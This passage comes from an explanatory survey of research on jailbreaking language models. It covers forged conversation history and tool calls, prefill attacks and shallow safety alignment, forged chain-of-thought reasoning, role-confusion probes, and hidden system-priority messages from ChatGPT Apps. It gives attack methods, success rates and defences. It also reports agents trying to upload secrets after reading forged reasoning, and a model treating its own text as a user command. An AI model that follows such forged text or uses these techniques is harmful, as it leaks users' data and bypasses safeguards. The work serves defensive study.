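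The experiment doesn't show how much of this comes from the forged history and how much from the forceful final message, because Hao and colleagues didn't test that message after a harmless conversation. They did test histories taken from other jailbreaks. The success rate on GPT-4o fell to 21.9% with an attack that disguises harmful words and has the model reconstruct them, and was 60.8% with one that hides the harmful words in an invented scenario. They found that these histories were more obviously harmful, and the targets often refused to continue them. A forged history therefore has to look acceptable enough to continue, as well as show the assistant already complying.

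After the first stage, an attacker already has a harmful answer from the weaker model, so attacking the target is only worthwhile if its answer adds something. On GPT-4's five-point scale of harmfulness, the targets' answers to the 520 requests scored on average between 0.12 and 0.29 points higher than the borrowed conversations, which is a small difference. An automatic measure of similarity also suggested that the answers weren't just copies of those conversations. But neither measure shows whether the answers are more accurate or more useful.

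Hao and colleagues tried three defences. On GPT-4o, checking the prompt and its history with Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies harmful text, reduced the attack's success rate from 95.2% to 78.1%. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests, even when they come through the conversation history, reduced it to 12.3%. On the three Llama targets, the same instruction in the system prompt reduced the success rate to between 2.3% and 9.6%. The provider would have to add the instruction, because a jailbreaker who writes the system prompt would leave it out.

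They argue that companies rarely use such rules because they make models less useful. Their measurements support this more for Llama Guard than for the added instruction. On a test of whether a model correctly chooses to answer or refuse, GPT-4o's score fell from 98.2% to 82.0% with Llama Guard but only to 97.1% with the instruction. On a test of general helpfulness, the instruction lowered GPT-4o's score from 51.3% to 49.7%. This agrees with Anil and colleagues' result that a plain warning can be very effective against forged history. Neither group reports testing an attacker who knows about the warning and writes the history to counter it.

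### Forged records of the model's actions

A caller can also forge the tool calls in an agent's history. In an informal test, Petersson (2025) inserted tool-call messages that made the models appear to have emailed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He then asked follow-up questions and reported that their replies included "pretty crazy bad things". His LessWrong post gives no success rates and no comparison with models tested without the forged messages.

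Petersson wasn't sure whether he had found a problem. He wrote that some of the models were clearly role-playing, but he couldn't tell whether all of them were, or whether they would have done anything harmful if they weren't. He asked readers what the models should have done, since he thinks role-play is often fine.

This doubt applies less to the other attacks, because harmful instructions are just as useful to the person who wanted them even if the model was role-playing. Petersson's test mostly showed how the models would continue a story about themselves. A better test would be to give an agent a forged record and observe what it does next.

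Rodríguez Salgado (2026), in *History Anchors*, found that earlier behaviour in an agent's history can steer models towards unsafe actions. He also found an inverse-scaling pattern, in which more capable models did worse on safety. He considers these results a warning for agents whose history someone could replay or forge. Such histories often span several sessions, and different programs increasingly share them, so someone other than the person instructing the agent may have altered its record.

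## Forcing the first words of the reply

With a prefill, the caller writes the first words of the model's next reply, and the model continues from there. A caller who only forges the history leaves the model to begin that reply.

Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, define the attack by what the next token depends on. A model normally draws the first token of its reply, y, from the probabilities P(y | x), where x is the request. After a prefill, it draws its first token from

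P(y | x, ŷ)

where ŷ is the opening the caller has imposed. If ŷ is k tokens long, the model's own text starts at token k + 1, and everything it writes afterwards also depends on ŷ. The opening can be a few words of agreement or, in what *J-Anchor* (2026) calls a deep prefill, several sentences or part of an answer.

In the chat template, a forged assistant message ends with a closing marker, so the model still writes a new message from the beginning. A prefill is placed at the start of that new message and has no closing marker, so the model continues from where it stops, perhaps partway through a sentence. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tried both methods to make models reveal hidden objectives, and treats prefilling as the stronger one.

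Developers mostly use prefill to set the output format. If a program needs JSON, the developer can start the reply with an opening brace, which makes the model unlikely to add an introduction that the program can't read. Unlike the structured output described earlier, a prefill controls only the opening, so the model can still refuse later in the reply. Some API providers have withdrawn the feature, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill its replies.

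### Safety training and the first few tokens

A model usually has to get past its own opening words before it can give a harmful answer. As a rough approximation,

P(harmful answer) = P(no refusal at the start) × P(harmful answer | no refusal at the start)

Suppose a model starts with something other than a refusal only 1% of the time, but gives a harmful answer in 60% of those cases. The chance of a harmful answer is then 0.6%, and the model looks safe. A prefill that replaces the refusal raises the first factor to 1, and the chance becomes 60%. (These numbers are invented.)

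Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly lowers the first factor. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training changes the model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its output. When they sent 330 harmful requests to the chat version of Llama 2 7B, 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". A chat version of Gemma 7B began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable".

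They then forced base models, which have had no safety training, to begin their replies with similar phrases. GPT-4, as judge, rated 68.6% of the Llama base model's answers and 85.4% of the Gemma base model's as harmful when there was no prefill. With a refusal phrase at the start, the rates fell to 2.1% to 16.4% for Llama and 1.0% to 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. A model could therefore look fairly safe in ordinary tests after learning little more than how to begin a refusal.

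To find out whether trained models had taken this shortcut, the researchers took harmful answers from a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo and compared each chat model's predictions with its base model's at every token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P_chat(t) · log[P_chat(t) / P_base(t)]

The sum runs over every possible next token t, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama and Gemma, D was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 to about 0.5.

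Low divergence late in an answer is weak evidence on its own, because two models may continue a half-written answer similarly for reasons unrelated to safety. Qi and colleagues' prefill test is more direct. They fixed the first k tokens of a harmful answer and let the chat models write the rest. As k grew, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) also found that longer prefills succeeded more often. A longer prefill both gives the model more harmful material to build on and takes it further past the point where it would refuse, and these tests don't separate the two effects.

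According to Qi and colleagues, the usual training methods do little to teach a model to refuse after the first words of a reply. People writing example replies for supervised training would rarely start a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so there is almost nothing to penalize.

Their experiment with further training fits this account. When they trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful questions and answers, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six parameter updates. The model's predictions changed most over the first few tokens. Shallow training may also help explain why GPT-4 answered more harmful requests in Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's earlier tests when it was told to avoid the usual wording of a refusal.

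*ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow, but the measurements above come from small models released in 2023 and 2024. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a training method whose effect lasted further into the reply also made models more resistant to prefills, which is some evidence that depth matters.

### A large test on open-weight models

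Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, of the non-profit FAR.AI, tested 50 open-weight models from six providers in February 2026. They used ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request they prepared 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, with five variants of each, making 115 attempts per request. A publicly available version of Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed wrote most of the openings, so an attacker wouldn't need to write them by hand.

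Two other models judged the answers without seeing the prefills. GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored how much each answer would help someone do harm, and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or not. Struppek and colleagues counted an answer as a success only if GPT-OSS-Safeguard gave it at least 4 out of 5 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. A strategy succeeded on a request if any of its five variants did.

They report two rates. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the most successful strategy worked, and the any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 23 worked. If three strategies work on 6, 5 and 4 of ten requests, and at least one of them works on 9, the best-strategy rate is 60% and the any-strategy rate is 90%. The first rate describes an attacker who has found one good method and always uses it, and the second describes one who tries every strategy and can recognize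 a useful answer.

For a baseline, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill and divided the replies into 23 groups of five. The table gives the results for six large models.

| Model | No prefill, best group of 5 | No prefill, any of 115 | Prefill, best strategy | Prefill, any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
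| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning left empty | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

(The paper's text puts Qwen3-Next Instruct's best-strategy rate above 90%, but its detailed results give 87.2%.)

How much the attack seems to matter depends on each model's baseline. DeepSeek-R1 already gave a harmful answer to most of the requests when asked often enough, so the prefill mainly saved the attacker time. Kimi-K2-Thinking refused more than 90% of the requests on all 115 attempts without a prefill, but for each request at least one prefill worked.

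Qwen3-Next Thinking was much more resistant to any single strategy. At least one strategy succeeded on more than twice as many requests as the best single strategy did, so different openings worked on different requests. A defence that blocked only the most successful opening would have left many of the others working.

#### Openings that fail

Recent models can often recover when a reply opens with a brief agreement to help. On these six models, a general statement of agreement succeeded on average only 19.6% of the time, and openings that scrambled the text also did badly. Agreement that mentioned the requested subject succeeded 47.1% of the time, and the most successful strategy averaged 73.7%. The simplest form of the shallow-alignment explanation, that all of a model's safety training is in its first few tokens, doesn't fully describe these models, because it implies that almost any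 opening that agreed to help should succeed.

#### Reasoning models

Several of the models write out their reasoning before answering, so an attacker can choose where to put the prefill. For most of these models, Struppek and colleagues put it at the start of the reasoning. In the successful attacks, the model typically wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused in its final answer. The researchers still counted these as successes, which is reasonable for open-weight models because whoever runs the model can read everything it writes.

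OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much harder to attack in this way, with an any-strategy rate of 25.1%. The rate reached 100% only when the attacker left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer, which is the version in the table. Reasoning seems to help the model detect the harmful request, but a caller who controls the whole input can skip the reasoning.

Struppek and colleagues also wrote openings for particular models that imitated how each one reasons about whether a request is safe. A tailored opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests with gpt-oss-120b. With Qwen3-Next Thinking, it succeeded on 54.8%, compared with 32.4% for the best general strategy. That rose to 83.8% when the attacker also cut the reasoning short. The researchers did little to refine these openings, so the results for the general strategies probably understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

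#### Model size

Larger models weren't generally more resistant to prefilling. In the best group of five plain queries, the smallest Llama 3 chat model tested (1 billion parameters) gave harmful answers to 64.2% of requests, and the largest (405 billion) to 23.5%. The best prefill strategy removed the larger model's advantage, raising the rates to 87.2% for the smallest and 91.1% for the largest.

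The any-strategy rates were also similar within most families, though many were so close to 100% that there was little room for them to differ. Among the reasoning models that Qwen released in July 2025, larger models did worse, with the any-strategy rate rising from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 77.7% at 30 billion and 84.4% at 235 billion.

### How retries and judges affect the figures

Retries matter even more here than in Microsoft's test, which allowed five. In the invented example above, the plain query had a 0.6% chance of getting a harmful answer. With 115 independent tries, it would get at least one about half the time. An any-strategy rate therefore means little without a baseline that allows the same number of attempts. This study provides such a baseline.

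Real attempts aren't independent, and retries help more against some models than others. Going from five plain queries to 115 raised the success rate against DeepSeek-R1 from 53.6% to 83.2%, but against GLM-4.7 only from 15.6% to 16.2%. GLM-4.7 apparently refused most requests consistently, so retries alone can't explain most of the increase it showed under prefill.

The best-strategy rate also somewhat favors the attacker, because it allows five variants per request and the researchers chose each model's best strategy after seeing all the results. An attacker who has never tested a model wouldn't know which strategy to use, although a strategy that averages 73.7% across six models would be a good first guess.

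The choice of judge can matter even more. For Qwen3-Next Instruct without a prefill, the any-of-115 rate was 11.2% according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard, 69.8% according to Qwen3Guard, and 7.3% when both had to flag the same answer. A researcher using only Qwen3Guard would have concluded that the model was unsafe even without an attack.

Requiring both judges to agree can also hide successful attacks. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the best-strategy rate was 87.7% by one judge and 97.2% by the other, but 32.4% when both had to agree. (Each judge's figure may come from a different strategy.) In one example in the paper, the model wrote harmful instructions in its reasoning and then refused. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which was instructed to ignore refusals that follow harmful content, scored the response as strong help, while Qwen3Guard rated it harmless. Some of Qwen3-Next Thinking's apparent resistance may therefore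 come from how Qwen3Guard treats late refusals. Struppek and colleagues describe the combined figure as a conservative lower bound. They also checked some answers by hand and found a few errors in both directions, which they don't think affect the overall pattern.

### Quality of the answers

A jailbreak is less useful if it makes the model less capable. To test this, the researchers put similar openings before the answers to 500 harmless mathematics questions. When its reasoning was left empty, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy, initially 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points with almost all strategies. On a set of difficult science questions, it fell by 14.8 points on average. The tailored opening, which kept some reasoning, lowered accuracy by only 4.8 points in mathematics and 4.1 in science. The two Qwen3-Next models lost little or no accuracy in mathematics with most strategies.

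Attackers can also use a version of an open-weight model whose parameters someone has edited to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues compared successful prefill answers with answers from such versions, and had GPT-5.2 choose the more detailed one in each pair. It chose the prefill answer 86.9% of the time for gpt-oss-120b, but the edited model's answer 85.8% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Where an edited version is available and gives better answers, a defence against prefills alone would do little to stop someone willing to download it.

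The researchers didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have required specialists in sensitive subjects. They expect most of the answers to be right because the same models are generally accurate on harmless questions. Most of the requests were fairly general and needed factual knowledge more than reasoning. An attacker who needs help with a specialized technical problem might lose more from skipping the reasoning stage, but the study didn't include such requests.

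### Prefill on closed models

Companies that keep their models' parameters private can refuse prefills or put filters around the model, but their own tests show whether the model itself has become more resistant. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable than other recent Claude models to prefill attacks". At the time, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the most capable model it had trained. Fable 5 has the same parameters with additional safeguards, so it presumably has the same underlying weakness.

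Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, both observed that Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue a prefill in which it appeared to have already begun a misaligned action on its own initiative. Anthropic considers this behaviour neither entirely new nor actively dangerous. As in Petersson's test with forged tool calls, a model that continues such an action might not start one itself.

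## Forged turns and reasoning inside ordinary text

Editing the history and prefilling the reply both require control over the request itself. Microsoft says services that store conversations themselves are not vulnerable to its Context Compliance Attack, but their users can still format a message to look like earlier turns. This preserves history integrity, because every turn reaches the model exactly as its author wrote it, yet the model may continue as if the imitation turns had taken place.

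### Testing whether a model accepts a forged history

Wei and colleagues tested this through APIs, with an attacker who controlled only the text of one user message and knew nothing about the target model, including its chat template. They used an automated search to look for layouts that each model would treat as real turns.

To measure acceptance separately from harm, they used a harmless memory test. The model first has a short genuine conversation. The next user message contains a second, invented conversation and asks the model to repeat its last reply word for word. A model that repeats the invented reply has taken the imitation for history. Models often paraphrase, so the researchers scored the overlap:

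S(a, m) = |T(a) ∩ T(m)| / |T(m)|

Here a is the model's answer, m is the invented reply it should repeat, and T gives the set of tokens in a text. If m contains 20 different tokens and a includes 14 of them, the score is 14/20 = 0.7. This is above the researchers' threshold of 0.5, so the reply counts as retrieved.

The response retrieval rate of a layout is the share of N test cases in which the answer matches the invented reply and doesn't match the genuine one:

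R = (1/N) Σ 1[S(a, m_invented) > 0.5] × 1[S(a, m_genuine) < 0.5]

Each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The second condition excludes cases where the model repeats both replies, which would show only that it had read them. Wei and colleagues used 100 cases per layout. They had already removed cases where a model failed even with the invented conversation in its proper format, so the rate covers only conversations the model could handle.

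The best layouts scored 98% on GPT-3.5 and between 82% and 99% on seven open-weight models. Formats designed for other companies' models often worked too. OpenAI's format scored at least 85% on every open-weight model except InternLM 7B, where it scored 62%. But the format of the Vicuna models scored only 1% on Gemma 2 9B.

#### From accepting the history to giving a harmful answer

The researchers then added forged turns to existing jailbreaks. The turns showed the assistant agreeing to help, and some included examples of it helping. One of the jailbreaks was a blunt command to ignore instructions, and another replaced the sensitive words in a request with neutral symbols. The table gives the higher result from the two kinds of forged history, with and without examples.

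| Model | Best retrieval rate | Blunt command alone | With forged history | Disguised words alone | With forged history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 1% | 1% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 2 13B | 95% | 0% | 1% | 68% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 5% | 26% | 62% | 77% |
| Vicuna 7B | 96% | 2% | 66% | 77% | 94% |
| InternLM 7B | 82% | 1% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

Llama 3 8B accepted the invented conversation in 92% of the memory tests, but forged history did not make the blunt command more successful. A model can therefore treat forged text as its own earlier words and still refuse the next request. The success rates that Wei and colleagues highlight, 97% to 98% on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, came from adding forged history to the disguised-word attack, which already worked well on some models without it. All the models in the study are now several generations old.

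Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a common refusal phrase as a success. Using GPT-4 to check whether the replies' content was harmful lowered the success rate by up to 15 percentage points, because some replies accepted the request without elaborating, strayed from the subject, or explained how to prevent the harm.

Two comparisons help show that the layout matters as well as the words. In the first, the researchers inserted two invented exchanges in which the assistant agreed with a stereotype, then asked whether it agreed with another. Models that normally disagreed often said they agreed. When the researchers replaced the markers between turns with blank space but kept the words, only Vicuna 13B changed its answers much.

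In the second comparison, one version of the prompt openly asked the model to continue a conversation supplied by the user, while the other disguised the same conversation as chat history. The disguise raised the success rate on most of these models, from 53% to 73% on Vicuna 7B and from 39% to 91% on ChatGLM2 6B, but lowered it from 82% to 73% on InternLM 7B.

### Moving API attacks to a website

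*Dialogue Injection Attack* assumes a stronger attacker, who knows the target's chat template and can type its real markers. If the service lets those markers through, the model receives the same tokens as it would from an API caller with a forged history. A user of a chat website can then carry out attacks that seem to need an API, such as imitating system messages and assistant replies or adding a series of worked examples.

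A website user can also approximate a prefill by putting the beginning of a harmful answer in the forged history, then using the real request to ask the assistant to continue it. This is weaker than a true prefill because the model still begins a new message. The paper's first attack uses this method.

The second attack has the model do a text-editing exercise before it answers, so that the harmful material comes later in the reply. It builds on a finding that two Llama models assigned a higher probability to the opening of a harmful answer when harmless text came before it. That result fits the evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. Both attacks also include a fake system message and forged exchanges in which the assistant promises never to refuse.

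The table gives success rates for one attempt at each of 520 harmful requests. Each range covers the results from two versions of Llama Guard, the automatic judge.

| Model | Continuing a forged answer | Delaying the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 57–62% | 60–79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0–2% | 65–80% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91–98% | 29–41% |
| GPT-4o | 13–23% | 53–74% |

The first attack worked on most requests with Llama 3 8B and on almost none with Llama 3.1 8B. *Dialogue Injection Attack* suggests that developers had learned to defend against prefills by then. The second attack still worked on the newer model, so that defence apparently didn't extend to harmful text later in the reply. With up to ten attempts per request, the success rate reached 89% on Llama 3.1 8B and 82% on GPT-4o. The paper reports that the two attacks got past five defences an average of 93% and 82% of the time.

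### Rejecting special tokens

A provider can prevent users from typing the real markers. A special token has its own number in the model's vocabulary, so software can distinguish it from ordinary characters that look the same on screen. OpenAI's API returns an error when it finds one in a user's text. Another approach is to split the marker into several ordinary tokens that spell out the same characters. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell describe how this may happen to a reasoning marker typed into Claude.

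Either measure blocks the route *Dialogue Injection Attack* relies on, but Wei and colleagues found that an attacker doesn't need the real markers. Their disguised-word attack succeeded on 61% of requests to GPT-3.5 when it used OpenAI's own format, and most of the failures were requests the API rejected. With the formats of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Vicuna, the success rate was 100%. OpenAI's software didn't treat these markers as special, but the model still responded to them as boundaries between turns.

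Blocking every lookalike would be much harder. A filter for particular symbols would miss new layouts, and blocking anything that resembles dialogue would also reject the interview transcripts, play scripts and chat logs that people paste in for legitimate reasons. Rejecting tokens also doesn't stop an API caller who can put forged messages in the proper fields.

Hiding which template a model uses doesn't help much if the template is public. *Dialogue Injection Attack* includes a test that identifies which of two known templates a service uses, and with ten queries it was right about 90% of the time or more. Changing the template after training can also make a model less helpful. When the researchers briefly retrained Gemma 2 2B to use Llama 3's template, its score on a test of general helpfulness fell from 41.2 to 28.8. A company that trains its own model from the start could choose a private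 template, but lookalikes might still work on the model.

### How models represent the speaker

A model that continues from a forged turn may have identified the text as the user's and gone along with it anyway, or it may have failed to identify whose text it was, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) calls role confusion. The replies look the same in both cases, so the paper's authors, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, tried to distinguish them by examining the model's internal activity.

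Their main tool is the role probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state at one token and estimates which role's markers surround that token. The roles are system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning. A probe of this kind gives each role r a probability

P(r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_k exp(w_k · h + b_k)

where h is the list of numbers representing the token inside the model, and the weights w and offsets b are what the classifier learns. The model itself doesn't change. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the reasoning role a token's "CoTness", after chain of thought, a common name for a model's written reasoning, and the probability for the user role its "Userness".

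The researchers trained the probe on 250 passages of web text that had nothing to do with chat, putting each passage inside the markers of every role in turn. The words were identical in each copy, so only the markers could distinguish the roles. In ordinary conversations, user messages tend to look like questions and reasoning tends to look like analysis, so a probe trained on them could score well by learning the style and ignoring the markers. The researchers also added filler to keep the passages at matching positions and left the marker tokens themselves out of the training data.

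They accepted a probe only if it identified both the markers around web text it hadn't seen before and the speakers in real, correctly labelled conversations. The probe had never trained on any such conversations.

#### What happens when style and labels disagree

The researchers then changed the labels in a gpt-oss-20b conversation about growing tomatoes. The table shows the average probability that the probe gave to each text's original role.

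| Labels in the conversation | Reasoning text | Assistant text | User text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 96% | 74% |
| Removed | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| Everything labelled as the user's | 85% | 92% | 82% |

The probe's scores hardly changed when the markers were removed, even though it had learned only from markers. When every word was labelled as the user's, the probe still gave the reasoning text only a 2% probability of being the user's. Ye and colleagues conclude that writing in the style of reasoning has the same internal effect as putting text inside reasoning markers, and that the style has the stronger effect when the two conflict.

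They repeated the test on 200 conversations with four open-weight models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Qwen. This time they labelled the conversations as tool output, which is how an instruction hidden in a web page reaches an agent. With correct labels, the users' messages had an average Userness of between 84% and 99.7%, depending on the model. With the tool label, it was still between 76% and 88%, and the probability for the tool role never exceeded 20%.

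Position seems to matter more than style for system messages. On gpt-oss-20b, unlabelled text at the start of the context scored close to 100% for the system role, while a correctly labelled system prompt that began 100 tokens in scored about 5%, so the correct label alone was a weak signal of the role. A model may learn to rely on position because genuine system prompts nearly always come first.

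The probe is a limited measure of how the model represents roles. It has to divide 100% among the roles it was trained to identify, even when the text has no label. It was also trained on web text, and conversational text could push the model's activity in the same direction for some other reason. In their footnotes, Ye and colleagues make the narrower claim that style and markers have overlapping effects along the directions the probe measures. The evidence on reasoning comes mainly from gpt-oss-20b. In their essay, they say that many models don't separate reasoning from other roles so cleanly, though every model they tested separated the user from the assistant.

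### Forged reasoning

If a model recognizes its own reasoning by style, an attacker could get a harmful request approved by adding fake reasoning in that style. Ye and colleagues developed this attack in late 2025 for an OpenAI contest to find weaknesses in its models, and won. A second model writes a short passage that imitates the target's reasoning and concludes that the request is allowed. The attacker adds the passage to an ordinary user message and sends it once, without trying different wordings.

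Providers' checks on reasoning blocks don't apply here, because the forged passage arrives as the user's text, with the user's label.

Ye and colleagues tested the attack on six OpenAI models with StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The models answered at most 4% of the requests without an attack or with standard jailbreaks. With forged reasoning, the average success rate was 60%. It was above 80% on o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and between 17% and 52% on the three GPT-5 models. On three models from other companies, the rates were 92% for GLM-4.6, 84% for Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% for MiniMax-M2.

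The quality of the forged argument made little difference to the success rate. Some passages gave a plausible policy reason for answering, while others gave an absurd one, such as the colour of the user's shirt. Their success rates were 60% and 63%. A model that was weighing the argument as a claim from the user should have accepted the absurd reasons less often.

#### Stealing data from an agent

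The same technique works as prompt injection, where the attacker is someone other than the user. The researchers gave agents a file of simulated passwords and keys and asked them to summarize a Wikipedia page. Each page contained a hidden command to send the file to an outside server. On its own, the command worked on 26% of the pages with gpt-oss-20b and on no more than 2% with any other model. When the pages also contained forged reasoning in favour of the command, it worked on 56% to 70% of them, depending on the model.

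These figures count attempts to send the file, whether or not the upload worked. In one published example, the user had told the agent to be careful about malicious commands in the page. The agent first noted that it shouldn't upload secrets, then followed the forged reasoning and tried to upload them.

#### Removing the style

Ye and colleagues had the second model rewrite each forged passage in more normal language while keeping its argument, to separate style from content. The average success rate on StrongREJECT across the six models fell from 61% to 10%, and every model showed a large drop. They also report in their essay that changing one common two-word phrase lowered success by 19%.

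The probe's scores on gpt-oss-20b fell as well. The original forgeries had an average CoTness of 79%, higher than the 68% for the model's genuine reasoning, perhaps because the forgeries exaggerate its habits. The plain rewrites averaged 29%, and the probe gave them a 63% probability of being the user's text. CoTness also rose as the model read further into a forged passage. Ye and colleagues suggest that a similar build-up might help explain many-shot jailbreaking, but they haven't tested this.

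### Cause or correlation

The rewriting experiment is good evidence that style causes the attack to succeed. When the researchers changed the style and tried to hold everything else constant, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The rewriting may also have weakened some of the arguments, but that could hardly explain so large a fall, since absurd arguments worked about as well as plausible ones.

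The experiment doesn't establish why style has this effect. Ye and colleagues propose that style makes the model represent the text as its own reasoning, and that this leads it to comply. Style could instead raise the probe's score and weaken refusals through separate mechanisms. For example, the models may have learned in training that text in this style usually comes before an answer, whoever wrote it.

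The researchers support the middle step by showing that CoTness predicts success. They grouped 626 attempts by their CoTness, measured before the model wrote anything. In the lowest group, 9% succeeded, and in the highest, 90%. But half of the attempts used the original forgeries, which generally had high scores and succeeded, and half used the plain rewrites, which generally had low scores and failed. This difference between the two sets could produce much of the trend by itself. A similar trend among the original forgeries alone would be more convincing.

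A second test avoids part of this problem. The researchers kept the wording of a command to steal data fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 frames. Some frames attributed the command to the user, some attributed it to a tool, and some gave no source. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the attack's success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. Frames that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness, so stating a false source in plain words was enough to raise the score.

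A frame that names the user might work better for reasons unrelated to Userness, so the researchers also fitted a model that takes the claimed source into account:

log[p / (1 − p)] = −2.16 + 6.01U + 0.84C_user − 0.64C_tool

Here p is the probability that the attack succeeds and U is the command's Userness, from 0 to 1. C_user is 1 if the frame claims the text is the user's, C_tool is 1 if it claims the text is a tool's, and each is otherwise 0. Raising U by 0.1 multiplies the odds of success by e^0.601, or about 1.8, when the claimed source stays the same. Userness therefore helps predict success even when the claimed source is known. But the frames still differed in wording and layout, and some other feature could have raised both Userness and the success rate.

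A more direct experiment would keep the text the same and change the model's internal activity along the direction that the probe reads. If lowering CoTness this way restored refusals, that would be strong evidence that the perceived role causes the behaviour. Pan and colleagues did something similar when they shifted a model's activity to reverse the effect of a tool schema. Ye and colleagues describe their results as causal, but they haven't run this experiment. So far, the evidence shows that style has a causal effect on the attack's success and that the perceived role is strongly correlated with it.

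#### Newer models

Ye and colleagues say that the leading closed models can now mostly resist forged reasoning. They think these models have learned to notice when a passage doesn't sound like their own thinking, rather than to use the labels better. They consider this a safety problem because a model that distrusts its own reasoning may be less reliable. If they're right, a more accurate imitation might still work, but they don't report testing one.

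They also point to a kind of role confusion that can happen without an attacker. Claude sometimes writes text that sounds like a user's command and later treats it as a real one. An agent that does this could give itself permission for something the user never approved.

### Connected apps in ChatGPT

Even when the server stores the history, parties other than the user and the model may be able to add to it. In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Apps, which lets other companies' apps run inside a conversation. A user might connect one app for sightseeing and another for hotels, then plan a trip using both. The model reads the results from every app in a shared context and decides which app to call next.

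In *Confused ChatGPT*, Wang, Jha and Lin (2026) examined how an app can misuse this shared context. They collected the public listings of all 888 apps available in May 2026, up from 122 the previous December, and analysed the code the apps run in the user's browser. They found that any connected app can post a message into the conversation for the model to act on. Seventy-five of the apps used this feature. In the cases the researchers checked by hand, the apps used it for legitimate purposes, such as asking the model to summarize results.

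The feature also accepted two undocumented options. One gave the app's message the priority of a system message, and the other hid it from the user. Together they let an app add a hidden instruction that outranked the user's. The researchers found no outside app using either option, and suspect that OpenAI built them for its own apps.

In this attack the user is the victim, and the attacker is the developer of an app the user has connected. Wang and colleagues built a malicious sightseeing app and a harmless hotel app to test two versions. In the first, the sightseeing app answers a question about Tokyo normally but also plants an instruction in the conversation. When the user later asks for a hotel in Tokyo, the model has the hotel app search in Osaka. The hotel app works correctly throughout, so the user is likely to blame it or the model. In the second, the planted instruction makes the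 model call the hotel app immediately, without a request from the user.

Both versions of the attack worked on all six ChatGPT models tested: o3, two versions of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. They needed only the documented feature, although one version of GPT-5.2 required different wording. The researchers ran several separate conversations for each model and attack but did not report the number of runs or the success rate, so the results show that these models were vulnerable but not how often an attack would work. The test was also small, with one simple hotel tool and a wrong city as the harm. A real attacker would have to get the app through OpenAI's review, although an approved app can still fetch its message text from its developer's server.

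Wang and colleagues also tried other ways of getting instructions into GPT-5.5's context. Instructions in the description of an app's tool influenced the model, as did instructions hidden in a suggested quotation if the user clicked to send it. But the model ignored every instruction the researchers placed in the structured data that a tool returned.

Role confusion may explain some of these results, but others can occur without it. When an app uses the hidden option for system priority, the platform gives the app's text the wrong label, so even a model that read every label correctly would follow the instruction. The version of GPT-5.2 that needed different wording had a similar problem, because ChatGPT presented the app's message as the user's.

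Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it out of scope for its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, because the programme treats prompt injection as a model behaviour issue. The undocumented options still worked in May. The researchers could see only the code that runs in the browser, so OpenAI may have other protections on its servers. If it does, they didn't stop the test attacks.

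They recommend removing the two options, which would not limit apps that follow the documentation. ChatGPT could also show every message that an app posts, with the app's name, and ask the user before one app's message triggers a call to another app. A more thorough change would give each app its own context and pass only selected results to the main conversation. Even then, a model would have to read those results to decide what to pass on, and an instruction hidden in them could influence that decision.

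## Checking that the conversation history is genuine

Microsoft proposed two remedies for forged history when it published the Context Compliance Attack in March 2025. A provider can keep the conversation on its own servers, or sign it cryptographically and check the signature when the caller sends it back.

### Keeping the history on the server

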